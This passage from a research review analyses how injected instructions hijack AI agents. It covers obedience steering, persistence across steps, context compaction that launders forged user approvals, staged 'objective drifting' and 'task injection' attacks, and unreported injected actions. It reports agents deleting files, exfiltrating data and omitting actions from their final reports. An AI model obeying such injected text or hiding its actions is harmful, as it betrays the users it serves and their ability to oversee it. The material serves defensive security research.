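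Changing the activations directly is a stronger test. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compared activations from paired runs that differed only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. The average difference gives a direction that an experimenter can subtract from or add to the activations as the model reads the injected text. If this direction carries the decision to follow the instruction, subtracting it should make the model obey less often, and adding it more often. Subtracting it reduced obedience in all five open models tested. Adding it increased obedience in four, for example from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the fifth already obeyed every time. Adding random directions of the same size never increased obedience.

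Russinovich also found two directions that cleanly separated attacks from other text but had no effect on behaviour, so detecting an attack does not necessarily reveal its cause. The direction for perceived role influenced obedience on one model but not on another, so role confusion may explain some models' failures better than others'. Attacks that changed only an argument in a legitimate call, such as the bank account on an invoice, worked differently, and the probes could detect the model's decision only once it was writing the argument, not while it processed the injected text.

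When an attack calls for a new action, there is good evidence that the agent decides whether to follow the instruction, and that an experimenter can push this decision in either direction. But Russinovich scored these attacks by whether the attacker's action went through, which may take only one tool call. The scores therefore don't establish whether an agent that decides to follow the instruction is still following it ten steps later.

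### From the attacker's words to the agent's own

An injected instruction that fails at first may succeed later, because the model reads it again at every step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted injections. The table gives the attack success rate for undefended agents by run length and the round in which the injection first appeared.

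| Rounds in the run | Injected in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
| 4 | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that persistence gives the attacker repeated opportunities. This is plausible, but repeated opportunities alone can't easily explain the whole increase. An injection in the first of two rounds, with one round still to come, succeeds 15.87% of the time. If every later round offered the same independent chance, an injection with three rounds still to come would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.1587)³, or about 40%, of the time, well below the measured 60.53%. Longer tasks may differ in other ways that help the attacker. The zero success rates for injections in the final round may also be partly an artefact, because an agent that obeyed such an injection would usually have made another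 tool call, and that round would no longer have been the last.

Once the assistant accepts the instruction, the original source matters much less. After the assistant puts the outside address in its plan and copies that address on the first invoice, the context correctly labels both the plan and the tool call as the assistant's own output. Even a model that perceived every role perfectly would read them as its own decisions, which it has learned to trust and continue. Forged reasoning can succeed even when its justifications are absurd, which suggests that models examine text they take to be their own reasoning very little, although this is only indirect evidence about reasoning a model actually wrote.

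Studies of goal drift, an agent's departure over time from the goal it was given, suggest how strongly an agent's history influences it. Most put agents under pressure to change course, but without an attacker's injected instruction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as maximising profits, while news articles and emails from stakeholders favoured a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. None of these messages directly told the agent to change its goal.

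Arike and colleagues scored drift by how the agent spent its money. Let φ_b be the share of the available budget that went into stocks suited to the assigned goal in a run without pressure, and φ_e the share in the run under test. The score is

GD = φ_b − φ_e

or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that puts 80% of the budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to pursue that goal alone, nearly eliminated this drift.

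The forceful prompt was less effective when the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal, maximising profits, before returning to its main goal of minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profits, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell their old holdings more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

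Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because the goal was far back in the context. They replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's turns with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced turns. This suggests that an agent tends to continue whatever pattern its earlier turns set, and that distance alone causes much less drift. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

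Newer models resist the same pressure much better, but some adopt drift that another model began. Menon and colleagues repeated the fund experiment with seven models from 2025 as well as GPT-4o-mini, and only GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably over 30 steps. They then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let each of the other models continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had not drifted noticeably when they started afresh, but here they adopted the drift and generally increased it, even though their system prompt still contained the original goal. Qwen3-235B inherited the drift despite keeping to the system prompt better than most models in the direct test of conflicting instructions.

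An injected objective could plausibly persist in the same way. After the assistant has sent the stranger copies of twenty invoices, its context contains twenty examples of doing so, which could lead it to do the same with the twenty-first. If so, a long run would favour the attacker's instruction only after the agent had started to follow it. Before that, the pattern of ordinary work would favour the owner's request. The drift studies do not test this directly, and an injected command differs from the pressure they apply in at least one way, because the model may recognise it as an attack.

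### What compaction does to an instruction's source

Long runs eventually outgrow the context window, and the agent has to compact its history. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on a small coding agent, gives the procedure in detail. Before each model call, the program compares the length of the history in tokens, τ(H_t), with a fixed fraction ρ of the window size W. It compacts the history when

τ(H_t) ≥ ρW.

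If the history is too long to summarise, the program first removes the oldest turns. It then requests a summary and rebuilds the context as one system block and one user message. This removes all the tool results and the markers that identified them. If the summary includes the supplier's procedure for copying invoices, the model receives it again, this time outside any tool result.

The model usually cannot check the summary it is working from. Most deployed agents keep the full history in storage but give the model only the compacted version after compaction, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an error in the summary cannot be detected from the compacted text alone. The assistant can therefore trace the copying rule to the supplier only if the summary happens to mention the supplier.

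Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, measured how often that source disappears in nine coding agents. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue pass their history to the summariser as separate messages, each with its role in a field that outside text cannot alter. The other five (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) first flatten the conversation into one text with written labels for each speaker. An attacker can imitate such a label inside a file or web page, and the summariser then cannot tell the forged user message from a real one.

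Dabirsiaghi planted a forged approval from the user and counted the attack as successful when the summary presented the approval as the user's own. The attack succeeded in 87–100% of attempts on the five agents that flatten the conversation and in none on the other four. Summaries by Codex and Continue often kept the forged line too, but with a note that it came from a document. Adding a rule against following injected instructions stopped only 13–25% of attempts on a flattening design. The summariser could accurately record the forged line as the user's without obeying anything in it.

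How often agents acted on the false approval in their summaries varied. They ran the attacker's command nearly every time in short staged conversations, but only about 20–40% of the time with a full context window. In live sessions with pi, the rate was roughly 50%, compared with zero in matching sessions without the forged line. Most of the experiments used the real summarising prompts and models, but with a constructed conversation and a simple agent that had no approval checks. An AI model scored the summaries, though a second model agreed with it on all 18 sampled cases. Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security company.

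The zero for the four agents that keep roles separate seems to conflict with the finding by Ye and colleagues that models largely disregard role markers, but the models and tasks differ. Identifying where a passage came from is not the same as deciding whether to obey it. At the least, compaction need not erase a passage's source if the program preserves it up to the summary. The attack planted a permission for later use, so it does not show what happens to an objective that the agent is already pursuing. The summariser could correctly record such an objective as the agent's own plan, and separate role fields would not help.

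A summary can wrongly state that an agent has permission to do something, even when there is no attacker. Wenhui Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open models office and coding tasks, with a separate record of what they were allowed to do. After the earlier context was compacted into a summary, the next model call received only the system prompt and that summary. Two AI readers confirmed a false authorisation in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. The true rates may be higher, because the readers checked only summaries flagged by a rule-based filter. Of 42 such cases across several sets of runs, 18 followed an approval that had since been withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by someone who, much like the supplier in the invoice example, had no power to approve anything.

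To test whether the false sentences mattered, Chu reran the task from the moment of compaction with neutral filler in their place. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 of 48 in a later set. Chu pooled the first group of runs only after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Chu found no significant difference in a test specified in advance, which covered invented restrictions rather than approvals.

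OpenAI has reported a related problem in its training runs. According to Chu, its checks flagged 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's for instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. Another OpenAI report describes models that wrote instructions to themselves in their summaries. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a second-hand account of that report by the consultancy Convective, adds that the next model call ignored one summary's order to disregard the developer's messages, but another summary's limits on answer length and tool use were obeyed and led to a short refusal of a medical research task. If this pattern holds for injected text, an instruction that reads like a normal part of the job would be more likely to work after compaction than an obvious attack.

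### Noticing and returning to the task

An agent that has begun to follow an injection might still notice and return to the user's task. None of these experiments directly measures how often an agent stops on its own after starting an attacker's task. A low attack success rate doesn't measure this either, because it also reflects agents that never started the attacker's task.

Menon and colleagues provide the nearest evidence, since their measure of drift depends on what the agent holds at each step and can return to zero. When models took over the fund after it had drifted under GPT-4o-mini, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. In a harder version, models took over after GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and ten more failing to switch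 back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. A hijacked invoice assistant might similarly stop sending copies to the stranger but do nothing about those already sent.

Recovery was easier in a second setting, an emergency room where the agent had to order a queue of patients by insurance status despite pressure to go by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after inheriting a drifted run. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choice of actions or the length of the runs may explain the difference. In both settings, the correct goal was still in the agent's system prompt, and the agent didn't have to identify an attacker to recover.

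Rewriting the system prompt, which ranks highest in the instruction hierarchy, does not always redirect an agent either. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let each model maximise profits for 15 steps and then rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The experiment cannot show whether these two models overlooked the change or gave more weight to their own past actions. With either model, an owner who corrected the system prompt but left the history in place could not rely on the agent to adopt the new goal.

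Compaction can help or hinder recovery. Before their history was summarised, some of the agents in Dabirsiaghi's study inspected the files they had fetched. Whether they later ran the attacker's command depended partly on whether the summary kept their findings. If the summary drops the warning but keeps the false approval, the agent has to discover the problem again with less information. Putting the correct information next to the false statement is only a partial remedy. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary and added the true permissions below it, some agents still took the forbidden action.

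## Whether a redirected agent completes the attacker's task

An agent that adopts an attacker's instruction may still fail to carry it out. In the simplest attack, the attacker writes one text and has no further contact with the run, so the agent has to work out and perform every step alone. Some attacks inject further texts along the way, so a single injection is the most direct test of whether the agent can competently pursue the attacker's objective.

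The test has to separate starting from finishing. If *a* is the attempt rate and *s* is the attack success rate, the completion rate is

c = s / a,

which is the share of started attacks that the agent finishes. An attack success rate of 5% could come from an invoice assistant that hardly ever acts on the supplier's email. It could also come from one that nearly always tries to send the copies but gets lost in the mail program. The second assistant is the worse prospect for its owner, because a better model would remove the clumsiness that protects her.

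### Agents that started and got lost

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found this clumsiness in web agents, which operate sites through a browser. The tests ran on private copies of GitLab, where programmers keep code, and the forum Reddit. The attacker could post only what an ordinary user could. The 21 attacker goals included deleting a project, joining it as an owner and changing the email address on the victim's account. Each goal was paired with two easy user tasks and two ways of presenting the injection, which gave 84 tests per agent. GPT-4o read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the injection had diverted it. A program then checked the final state of the site to see whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

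Across all configurations, agents started the attacker's task in 16–86% of tests and completed it in 0–17%. The table shows some of these configurations. Its last column is the success rate divided by the attempt rate, which assumes that GPT-4o counted every completed attack as a started one.

| Agent | Started | Finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, capability instructions in the system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
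| o1, capability instructions in the developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o with annotated screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with tool calling | 53.6% | 0% | 0% |

Evtimov and colleagues labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand to find out where the attacks failed. In nearly half the runs, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. It sometimes returned to the user's task later, but often it clicked on things unrelated to either task, even while its reasoning showed it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". These runs are an intermediate case, because the agent had adopted the attacker's goal but lacked the skill to achieve it.

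The same agents also did poorly on ordinary tasks. On a set of GitLab and Reddit tasks with no injections, o1 succeeded 21% of the time, the GPT-4o agents 14–19% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 only 2%. o1's rate is close to its 19% completion rate on the attacker's tasks, which suggests that a hijacked o1 performed about as well on those as on ordinary ones. The two sets of tasks differ, though, so the match may be partly luck.

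Some of the agents also had very short memories. The program around GPT-4o showed it only the current page, the page's address and the user's request, not its earlier actions. GPT-4o could therefore easily lose the attacker's instruction when it moved to another page. An agent that keeps its whole history, as Codex does, would not lose the instruction this way, so the low completion rates from early 2025 are a poor guide to how often such agents would complete an attacker's task.

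### The gap in 2026

In short attacks, redirected agents now complete the attacker's task nearly as often as they start it. The best evidence comes from *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which later added models from 2026. It tested computer-use agents, which control a whole desktop as well as a browser. The injected text was in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file, and it targeted the user's own machine, for example by telling the agent to delete a system file.

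In the main test of 864 cases, each agent started on the page containing the injection and had ten steps. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%, while the computer-use version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempted 64.4% and completed 42.9%. Each agent thus completed around 70% of the attacks it attempted, compared with at most 27% in the WASP results above.

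Much of that difference comes from the attacks, many of which needed only a single command. Stealing data took longer because the agent had to find a file on the computer, open it and publish or send its contents through a website. No agent managed this on the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o attempted it in 88% and 73% of cases respectively. The ten-step limit may have cut some attempts short.

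Liao and colleagues then took 50 cases with especially high success rates and ran each agent from the start of the user's task for up to 50 steps. They sorted the outcomes by hand. All the agents in this table are computer-use versions of Claude.

| Agent | Never reached the injection | Ignored or detected it | Started but did not finish | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
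| Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| Opus 4.5 (46 runs) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 38 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Another ten of Sonnet 4.5's runs ended abruptly, and the published breakdown leaves three unexplained. Among runs that clearly either finished or failed, the completion rate rose from 78% for Sonnet 3.7 to 97% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for Opus 4.6. The newer agents also encountered more injections because they no longer got lost on the way to the page. When Opus 4.6 didn't recognise the attack, it always did what the attacker wanted. It was safer overall than Opus 4.5 only because it recognised the attack in 25 runs, compared with three for Opus 4.5.

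The researchers chose these 50 cases for their high success rates, so the cases are not a fair sample of attacks. They also don't show that the agents' goals had changed. The injected text presented the attacker's step as a requirement of the user's job and then gave directions for the rest of that job. Liao and colleagues report that the injections did not stop agents from completing their users' tasks. Most of these attacks therefore seem to have added a task, which the agent may have carried out because it falsely believed the job required it.

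Results for other kinds of agent support the same conclusion. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that revises its text after each failed run. On one data-theft benchmark, the paper scored separately whether the agent obtained the data and whether it also sent the data out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash obtained the data in 100% of cases and sent it in 90%. The rates were 62.5% and 60.2% for Qwen3.5-27B, 25.0% and 22.7% for GLM-5.1, and 75.0% and 44.5% for MiniMax-M2.7. Once they had the data, three of the four models sent it out at least 90% of the time, while MiniMax-M2.7 did so about 59% of the time. The attacker also fully succeeded on five of nine targets in Claude Code, which was running on MiniMax-M2.1 rather than a Claude model.

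*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. Indirect injection led to an unsafe state in 82–91% of episodes across five settings, which included GPT-6-Astra at three levels of reasoning effort. No model refused or asked for confirmation. Each rate may rest on very few episodes, since 82% and 91% are about 9/11 and 10/11. An agent can also reach an unsafe state well before it completes the attacker's task. More reasoning effort raised GPT-6-Astra's overall rate of unsafe states from 72% to 94%, but that rate includes deliberate misuse by the user, and the rates for injection alone varied much less.

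### How length should matter

Finishing a short attack does not guarantee finishing a long one. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability *q*, and the steps are independent, then it completes *n* steps in a row with probability

P = qⁿ.

An agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

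Setting P to one half gives n = ln 0.5 / ln q, the length of task the agent completes half the time. This is about 13 steps at 95% per-step accuracy and about 69 at 99%, so cutting the error rate to a fifth makes that length about five times as long. A small gain in per-step accuracy can therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks for an attacker.

Real agents can do better than the formula predicts because they can often repair mistakes. Suppose the agent with a 95% chance of completing each step notices every failure and can retry once. Its chance of completing a step rises to 99.75%, and it finishes all 20 steps about 95% of the time. Retrying works only when the failure is visible and reversible, so it would help an invoice assistant whose message bounced but not one that had sent the wrong file.

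Errors also tend to cluster. If an agent misunderstands how the accounts folder works, it will fail at every step that involves the folder, but in another firm it may have no trouble. Suppose that every step succeeds in half of all runs, and each step has a 90% chance of success in the other half. The average accuracy at the first step is still 95%, but the agent completes 20 steps in 56% of runs rather than 36%. When errors cluster, more runs succeed completely and more fail completely than the simple formula predicts.

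A hijacked agent faces a further hazard, because at any step it might notice the attack or drift back to the user's task. If it remains diverted from one step to the next with probability *h*, a rough model of the attacker's chances is

s = a · (q · h)ⁿ.

Performance on ordinary tasks is evidence about *q*, but *h* applies only when someone has tried to redirect the agent. In WASP, some attacks on GPT-4o failed because the agent made mistakes, and others because it returned to the user's task. The Opus 4.6 runs in which the attacker succeeded would be consistent with an *h* near one, at least over short tasks.

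### The missing measurement

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's competence on ordinary work by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. These horizons have lengthened rapidly, but no one appears to have published the equivalent figure for hijacked agents. A researcher could measure it by giving an agent tasks of increasing length, sometimes as the user's request and sometimes through an injection. If the horizon were shorter for the injected tasks, the difference would show how much competence the agent loses when the work comes from an attacker.

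*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a small study, comes closest to such an experiment. It compared a simple attacker goal with a more complex one in a robot system with two language-model components, a planner that divides the job into parts and an actor that carries them out. When the injection entered through the robot's observations, the average success score fell from 0.63 for the simple goal to 0.15 for the complex one. When it entered through the task description, scores for the complex goal were higher, at 0.35 to 0.60. The study's explanation is that the planner reads the task description and builds the attacker's steps into its plan, whereas only the actor sees the observations, and it has trouble pursuing a multi-step goal from one decision to the next.

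Each condition had only five runs, and an attacker who can write in the task description is close to giving direct orders. Still, the pattern suggests that an objective survives many steps more easily once it is in the agent's plan. An agent with a single working context does not separate planner from actor, so it plans with everything its tools return in view. An ordinary indirect injection against such an agent could therefore be closer to the more successful condition.

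OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes the boldest claim about length, that an attacker could steer the agent in the company's Atlas browser through harmful workflows lasting "tens (or even hundreds) of steps". The attacker was a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI chose this method partly because the harmful tasks it had in mind take many steps, and success or failure becomes clear only late in the run. The attacking model could try out a candidate text in a simulator, see the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the text several times before committing to it.

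The case OpenAI documented is much shorter. The attacking model placed an email in the user's inbox with an instruction to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. An agent that had only been given an extra task would normally have done both. But this agent did not have to choose between the two tasks, and sending one letter hardly tests whether it would have worked around obstacles.

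OpenAI gives no success rate, no distribution of run lengths and no example approaching a hundred steps. It also does not say how many of the steps served the attacker and how many were the user's work before the agent met the injection. The company was in a good position to know, since it could read reasoning that outsiders cannot see. It had already trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it found. The post is therefore a credible report that long hijackings were possible on an earlier version, but it does not show how common or how purposeful they were.

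### Fewer starts, better finishes

Newer agents are more capable once an attacker diverts them, but some are also much harder to divert. Developers report injection rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Evtimov and colleagues point out that many of the benchmarks behind these figures are private, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce the results or compare developers.

Public tests show how much attack success rates depend on the number of attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with an attacker that could adapt over up to 64 attempts per task. The figures are attack success rates for five of the seven agents.

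| Agent | Fixed injection | Up to 64 adapted attempts | Adapted, changing only the answer | Adapted, changing something in the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

When tested only on fixed injections, GPT-5.5 looks safer than Sonnet 5, and Kimi K2 looks about as safe as Haiku 4.5. Against an adaptive attacker, who can watch the agent and rewrite the injections, Sonnet 5 looks safer than GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 differ clearly. The adaptive attacker succeeds far more often, so a low success rate for old attack texts may show only that those texts no longer work.

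Repetition by itself does not explain these increases. If each attempt on GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49% chance of success, 64 attempts would succeed on about 27% of tasks, well below the 65% observed. The same calculation gives 73% for Sonnet 5, more than twice the observed rate. Sonnet 5 seems to have been vulnerable on certain tasks and nearly immune on the others, so more attempts helped the attacker little.

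The last column matters most for an agent's goals because an attack that changes the application requires the agent to act, while one that changes only the answer may not. Sonnet 5 almost always resisted attacks that change the application. The column does not measure persistence, since the published rates do not include the number of steps the changes took.

To see how the two trends might combine, suppose an old agent starts the attacker's task in 60% of attacks and gets 95% of steps right, while its successor starts it in only 30% but gets 99% of steps right. On a one-step attack, the success rate falls from 57% to about 30%, and the new agent looks nearly twice as safe. On a 20-step attack, the rate rises slightly, from about 22% to 25%, so a benchmark of short attacks would miss the increase.

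### The user's task and the final report

AgentDojo is a benchmark of this short kind. It gives an agent simulated tools for banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. Within each of these four settings, it combines every user task with every injected task, one pair per test. The version that Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, used has 949 such pairs. They write the usual condition for a successful injection as

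∃ t ∈ {1, …, T} : Cₜ serves Tₘ,

where *T* is the number of steps, Cₜ is the agent's tool call at step *t* and Tₘ is the attacker's task. A single call is enough to satisfy it.

AgentDojo records whether the agent also completed the user's task, which helps distinguish an agent that took on an extra task from one whose goal was replaced. For 510 attacks, Chen and colleagues report the attack success rate and the share of runs in which both tasks succeeded. Dividing the second figure by the first shows how often the agent still completed the user's task when the attack succeeded. With their strongest attack, this was about 60% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 56% for GLM-5.1, 47% for MiniMax-M2.7 and 38% for Qwen3.5-27B.

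The rest of the successful attacks left the user's task undone. Some of those failures probably had nothing to do with the injection, since agents also fail at ordinary work. But this can't account for all of them, because Qwen3.5-27B completed the user's task in about 92% of the runs where the attack failed. The setting also mattered. When an attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded, the agent still finished the user's task about 85% of the time in Slack but only 56% in banking.

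If the user's task is unfinished, the agent may have prioritized the attacker's task, or it may have lost track of the user's task or stopped too early. In the robot study, which used a similar classification, 44 of 80 runs were full hijacks and ten completed both tasks. Neither study made the two tasks compete for a limited resource, so it remains uncertain which task the agent prioritized, even when it left the user's unfinished.

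Whether users find out about an injected action depends a good deal on what the agent does last. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 runs in which older attacks had succeeded against four models. GPT-4o judged whether the agent's final message revealed the injected action. In runs where it did, about 71% of the agent's moves out of the attacker's task led straight to the final message. In the other runs, about 68% of these moves led back to the user's task. Lee and colleagues explain that agents tend to summarise their most recent work, so they leave out injected actions they took earlier.

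The researchers then designed an attack to bring the agent back to the user's task after the injected action. This attack produced the highest rate of successful but unreported attacks on all four models, 3.8 to 12.0 percentage points above the strongest earlier attack. The measure counts unreported successes as a share of all runs, so part of the increase could come from more attacks succeeding rather than from agents reporting a smaller share of them.

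An agent's failure to mention an added task is therefore weak evidence that it now works for the attacker, since the invoice assistant's report to its owner is true with or without the copies. Added tasks may even be harder for users to notice than replaced goals. The person who asked for an out-of-office reply could see that it was missing, but the owner of the firm gets exactly the work she requested.

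### Long tasks and incoherent errors

There is some evidence that agents become less purposeful in their mistakes as they work for longer, which would count against competent pursuit of an attacker's goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran each model at least 30 times on most of their questions and split its errors into two parts:

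error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a model's average departure from the right result, and variance is how much its results vary between runs. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no common direction.

Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. The tasks included science questions, questions about AI risk and SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems that agents solve with tools. Harder problems take longer, but that only partly explains the result. When Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each programming problem at the median number of actions, the errors in the longer runs were more incoherent, even though the two groups scored about the same.

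Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

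None of their tasks contained an injected instruction, and an injection changes what counts as an error. Suppose a hijacked invoice assistant sends a copy to the stranger in 90% of runs. A run scores 1 if the assistant sends the copy and 0 if it does not. The owner wants 0, so for her the squared bias is 0.81, the variance is 0.09 and the incoherence, which is variance as a share of total error, is 10%. The attacker wants 1, which reduces the squared bias to 0.01, leaves the variance at 0.09 and raises the incoherence to 90%. The same behaviour is therefore a consistent fault for the owner but an occasional, erratic one for the attacker.

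The finding about long tasks therefore also applies to how a hijacked agent fails at the attacker's task. An agent that has to work for hours would probably make scattered errors, as it would on any long job, and WASP's agents made such errors when they clicked on irrelevant parts of the page. The prediction that models will rarely pursue a wrong goal consistently applies much less well, because it concerns goals that a model might acquire without anyone intending it. An attacker states the goal in the text and relies on the model's trained ability to follow instructions.

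Hägele and colleagues note a related exception. They say their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that if developers train a model on a badly specified one, the resulting bias would come to dominate as the model's other errors shrink. An injection resembles a badly specified objective that arrives during the run instead of during training. If the comparison holds, a more capable model would pursue the attacker's goal more consistently, provided that it accepted the instruction.

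Incoherence also protects many victims less well than it protects one. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but they note that this is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent often cannot undo. An attacker with many targets does not need to reduce variance. Someone who sends the same email to a thousand firms can profit even if only a few of the firms' assistants complete the task.

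## Attacks that redirect an agent in stages

An attacker can often plant text in more than one place. For example, a seller writes every description in its own online shop, and anyone with an account can post in many threads of a forum. If an agent reads hostile text at several points in a run, the attacker can ask for only a small change each time, and later text may bring the agent back if it strays from the attacker's plan. This can make an attack more effective, but it also makes success harder to interpret, because the agent may work for the attacker only while new hostile text keeps arriving.

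### Objective drifting and task injection

In objective drifting, an attacker gradually shifts an agent towards a goal the user did not ask for, while the agent continues the user's task. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to find the cheapest shirt that meets her requirements. The attacker adds remarks to search results and product descriptions that favour something other than price, such as durability or a brand. Many of these remarks could pass for ordinary sales copy. As they accumulate, the agent gives price less weight and chooses a more expensive shirt.

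Task injection gives the agent an extra job and disguises the move from the user's job to the attacker's. If the attacker wants the user's order history, a product page that asked for it outright would have no visible connection with buying a shirt, and the agent would probably ignore the request. The page could instead mention a discount code in the user's inbox. An agent looking for a low price has a good reason to search there, and it finds a message from the attacker that makes the discount conditional on forwarding the order history. If *a* stands for the tool calls that the user's task needs and *a\** for those that the attacker's task needs, the attack inserts intermediate calls *â*, here the inbox search, so that the run goes

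a → â → a\*.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested both attacks on six models. Their benchmark has 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. The environments come from four other benchmarks, including AgentDojo and WebShop, a simulated online store. A planner model devises a strategy, an attacker model writes the hostile text and revises it in response to the agent's behaviour, and a judge model decides whether the attack has succeeded. GPT-5.1 is the planner and judge. The attacker is usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model without its safety constraints, but in task injection GPT-5.1 also writes and revises the texts. The attacker has up to 15 turns for objective drifting and five for task injection.

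### Results by model

An attack counts as successful only if it fully achieves the malicious objective. The last column gives the results of a conventional attack with one injected message, which Jiang and colleagues compared with task injection.

| Agent | Objective drifting | Task injection | Single injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 93.1% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 86.8% | 50.7% |
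| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 79.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 21.5% | 2.08% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 43.1% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |

Resistance to one attack does not guarantee resistance to another. GPT-5.1 almost always withstood the single injection and usually withstood task injection, but objective drifting succeeded against it in nearly three-quarters of cases. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.1's training may have taught it to distrust stray commands but not misleading claims about what a user wants. Developers have since released successors to all six models.

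Jiang and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 69.9% against GPT-5.1, and the project page for *AgentLAB* gives a figure above 70%. But the mean of the model's rates for the five types of attack is 60.2%. Without task injection, the attack that GPT-5.1 resisted best, the mean is almost exactly 69.9%, so the error may have come from omitting it. The overall figures for the other five models match their means.

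According to a plain-language summary of *AgentLAB*, most systems remain highly vulnerable to gradual attacks even when they resist one-shot attacks. In the comparison of single and staged injection, only GPT-5.1 resisted the single injection but was highly vulnerable to the staged one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both, and the other four models were vulnerable even to the single injection.

The two attacks also differ in their wording and number of attempts. The single injection was a stock message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. The staged attack used texts written for each case. In the published procedure, a failed attack is retried with new texts and a new run of the agent, for up to five rounds in total. Five independent tries with a 2.08% chance of success each would produce at least one success about 10% of the time, so repetition alone might account for a good part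 of the rise to 21.5% on GPT-5.1.

### What changed in the shopping agent

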